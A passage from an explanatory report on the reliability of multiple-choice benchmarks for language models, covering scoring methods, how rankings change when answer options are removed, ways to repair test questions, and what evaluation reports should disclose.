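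Using several templates shows how much a score depends on wording, and the average score is more reliable than the score from a single template. But averaging doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions the tester happened to choose, because five templates applied to 100 questions still cover only 100 questions. It also doesn't help when the answer options reveal the correct answer, since they do so in every template.

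The fifth remedy, from January 2026, is to choose between label scoring and string scoring for each question. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 22 models. On average, label scoring did far better on MMLU (63.6%, against 40.1%) and far worse on the continuation test HellaSwag (34.4%, against 70.8%). The researchers trained a small program to choose the method. Accuracy usually fell when the program learned from rules written by people, including by 17 points on OpenBookQA. Training it on the models' own results raised average accuracy by 5.7 to 7.4 points over the better of the two methods on three continuation tasks, but lowered it by 1.2 points on MMLU.

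These gains are hard to trust because the program's inputs include the position of the right answer. It could learn to choose label scoring whenever the right answer has the letter a model tends to pick. If two methods guessed independently on two-option questions, a program given the answer could reach 75% by choosing whichever method was right. On WinoGrande, a two-option test, Qwen3 0.6B rose from 52.9% to 81.2%, passing the larger Qwen3 8B at 71.3%. On SocialIQA, a test outside the program's training data, the average gain was only 0.07 points. Fixing one method per benchmark in advance is safer until someone repeats the experiment without the answer among the inputs.

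In June 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to change the models instead of the test, training GLM4-9B on questions in four forms: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open. The share of items it solved in all four forms rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. Rewriting only 30% of the training items raised the share to between 17.0% and 17.8%, while the same amount of training on multiple choice alone left it at 12.1%. Size mattered more than this training, since a model with 32 billion parameters solved 26.0% of the items in all four forms without it.

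The share of items solved in at least one form rose from 77% to 92%. This measure is less informative because a model that guessed on every true-or-false question would be counted as solving half of the items.

The multiple-choice control raised closed accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2% but left open accuracy at 26.6%, so the gap grew from 21 to 27 points. A developer who trains heavily on multiple choice can therefore improve a model's benchmark scores without improving the answers that users get. Training on all four forms raised open accuracy to 34.2% on questions from the same six benchmarks, but the gain was only 1.2 points on the open questions in a separate benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

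### Whether the form changes rankings

Chandak and colleagues found that removing the answer options lowers some models' scores more than others', which can change how the models rank. When they removed the options from suitable questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's output fell considerably in the ranking. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA-Diamond. Several proprietary chat models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up, and Chandak and colleagues suggest that this is because developers had optimised them for conversation. The fall of the other models is consistent with Liu and colleagues' control, which shows how training on multiple choice can raise a model's multiple-choice score without raising its score on questions without options.

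*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the study of six commercial chatbots, found no such changes. It tested the chatbots on BBC News stories for two weeks with five-option questions, then repeated one day's test in April 2026 with and without options, producing 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots scored 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models graded the replies. By the method used in the 100-question example, lucky guesses explain only about 3 points of the 16-to-17-point difference. All three graders agreed on 805 of the 850 replies.

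If the two forms' rankings were unrelated, six models would fall into the same order only once in 720 times, so the forms clearly measured something in common. But the result is a weaker test of ranking stability than Chandak and colleagues' comparison, because six models form only 15 pairs that could change places, while seventeen form 136. The chatbots' scores also ranged widely, from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main study. The weaker chatbots tended to lose more points without options, which widened the gaps between scores instead of changing the order.

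The order of the top models may be partly due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 were 0.6 points apart in the main study, which is less than one question in a test of 150. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 questions in four of the six languages, so its rank is based on a different set of questions.

The subject may also have kept the ranking stable. More than 70% of the chatbots' errors in the main study came from finding the wrong source or none at all. A chatbot with a poor search system will do badly in either form, whereas a physics question gives a model much more room to work backwards from the options. The two studies are therefore compatible. Rankings are likely to hold when the models differ greatly in an ability that both forms require, and to change when the models are close or their training favoured one form. A tester who wants to say that one model is better, without specifying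 the form, should check that it leads in both by more than chance would explain.

### The case for repairing multiple choice

Balepur and colleagues criticise multiple choice but would not abandon it. Some tasks, such as ranking search results, consist of comparing given answers, and a multiple-choice test measures these directly. Marking is also easy and reproducible. Even testers who prefer open questions often make them by removing the options from multiple-choice questions, so they benefit from better multiple-choice questions too. Balepur and colleagues argue that educators learned long ago how to correct many of the format's faults.

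Educators use checklists to catch ambiguous wording, missing context and distractors that are actually correct. Benchmark designers could do the same and publish the completed checklist with the data. The same writer or model should produce the right and wrong options. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, which helps explain why a program can easily tell them apart without the question.

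Contrast sets can reveal whether a model relies on such cues. These are pairs of questions with the same options but different right answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks which of the two increases moisture. A model that uses only the options will give the same answer twice and get one question wrong. If the tester gives credit only when both answers are right, that model scores zero.

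Negative marking lets a model leave a question blank and takes off points for wrong answers, which discourages guessing. With a penalty of t points for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t / (1 + t). The traditional penalty of 1/3 for four options sets this threshold at 25%, so a model that can rule out one option should still guess. A penalty of one point raises the threshold to 50%. The score then depends partly on how well the model judges its own certainty. Balepur and colleagues see this as an advantage, but it makes the score a less pure measure of knowledge.

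Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, helps to find bad questions. It estimates the ability θ of each model together with the difficulty b and discrimination a of each question. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a question with b = 0 and a = 1, a model with an ability of 1 is right 73% of the time and a model with an ability of −1 is right 27% of the time. If a is 3, they are right 95% and 5% of the time, so the question separates the two models much better. A negative a means that weaker models do better than stronger ones, which often points to a wrong answer key. The percentage of models that solve a question doesn't show this, because it is the same for a question that only the best model solves as for one that only the worst model solves, even though the second question is probably faulty.

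This method finds questions that separate models on whatever the whole test measures. If the test mainly measures skill at exploiting the answer options, the questions with the highest discrimination may be the ones that depend most on that skill.

Chandak and colleagues doubt that repair is the best use of effort. They expect specific questions with short, indisputable answers to be easier to write than better distractors, and the unsuccessful attempt to clean up HellaSwag supports this view. Repairs are worth making when a closed test is needed, but the repaired test still won't measure what a model would write unaided.

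### What a report should state

Many published results leave out details that a reader needs to interpret them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a set of reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, at least in part. Yet 16 of the 23 criteria in the full set had been within reach of at least one developer, so companies could disclose much more by copying one another. For any test that depends on the form of its questions, a report should include at least the following:

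- **The exact prompts**, with any worked examples and any opening words that the tester wrote for the model. If publishing the questions would spoil the test, the tester can publish the template alone, as Lee, Worland and colleagues did for both of their forms.
- **The options**, including their number and order, who or what wrote the distractors, and whether the model saw them before it reasoned.
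- **The scoring rule**, including the grading model and its instructions, any correction for chance, and the treatment of refusals.
- **Extraction failures**, counted separately from wrong answers. In the main news study, 137 of the 1,497 errors were malformed replies from chatbots that had found the right information, which cost them about one point of accuracy overall.
- **The spread across templates**, with the number of templates, the average score and the standard deviation.
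- **A hand-read sample** of replies, with its size and how often the human readers agreed with the automatic marks. Liu and colleagues checked 200 replies this way and found about 95% agreement.
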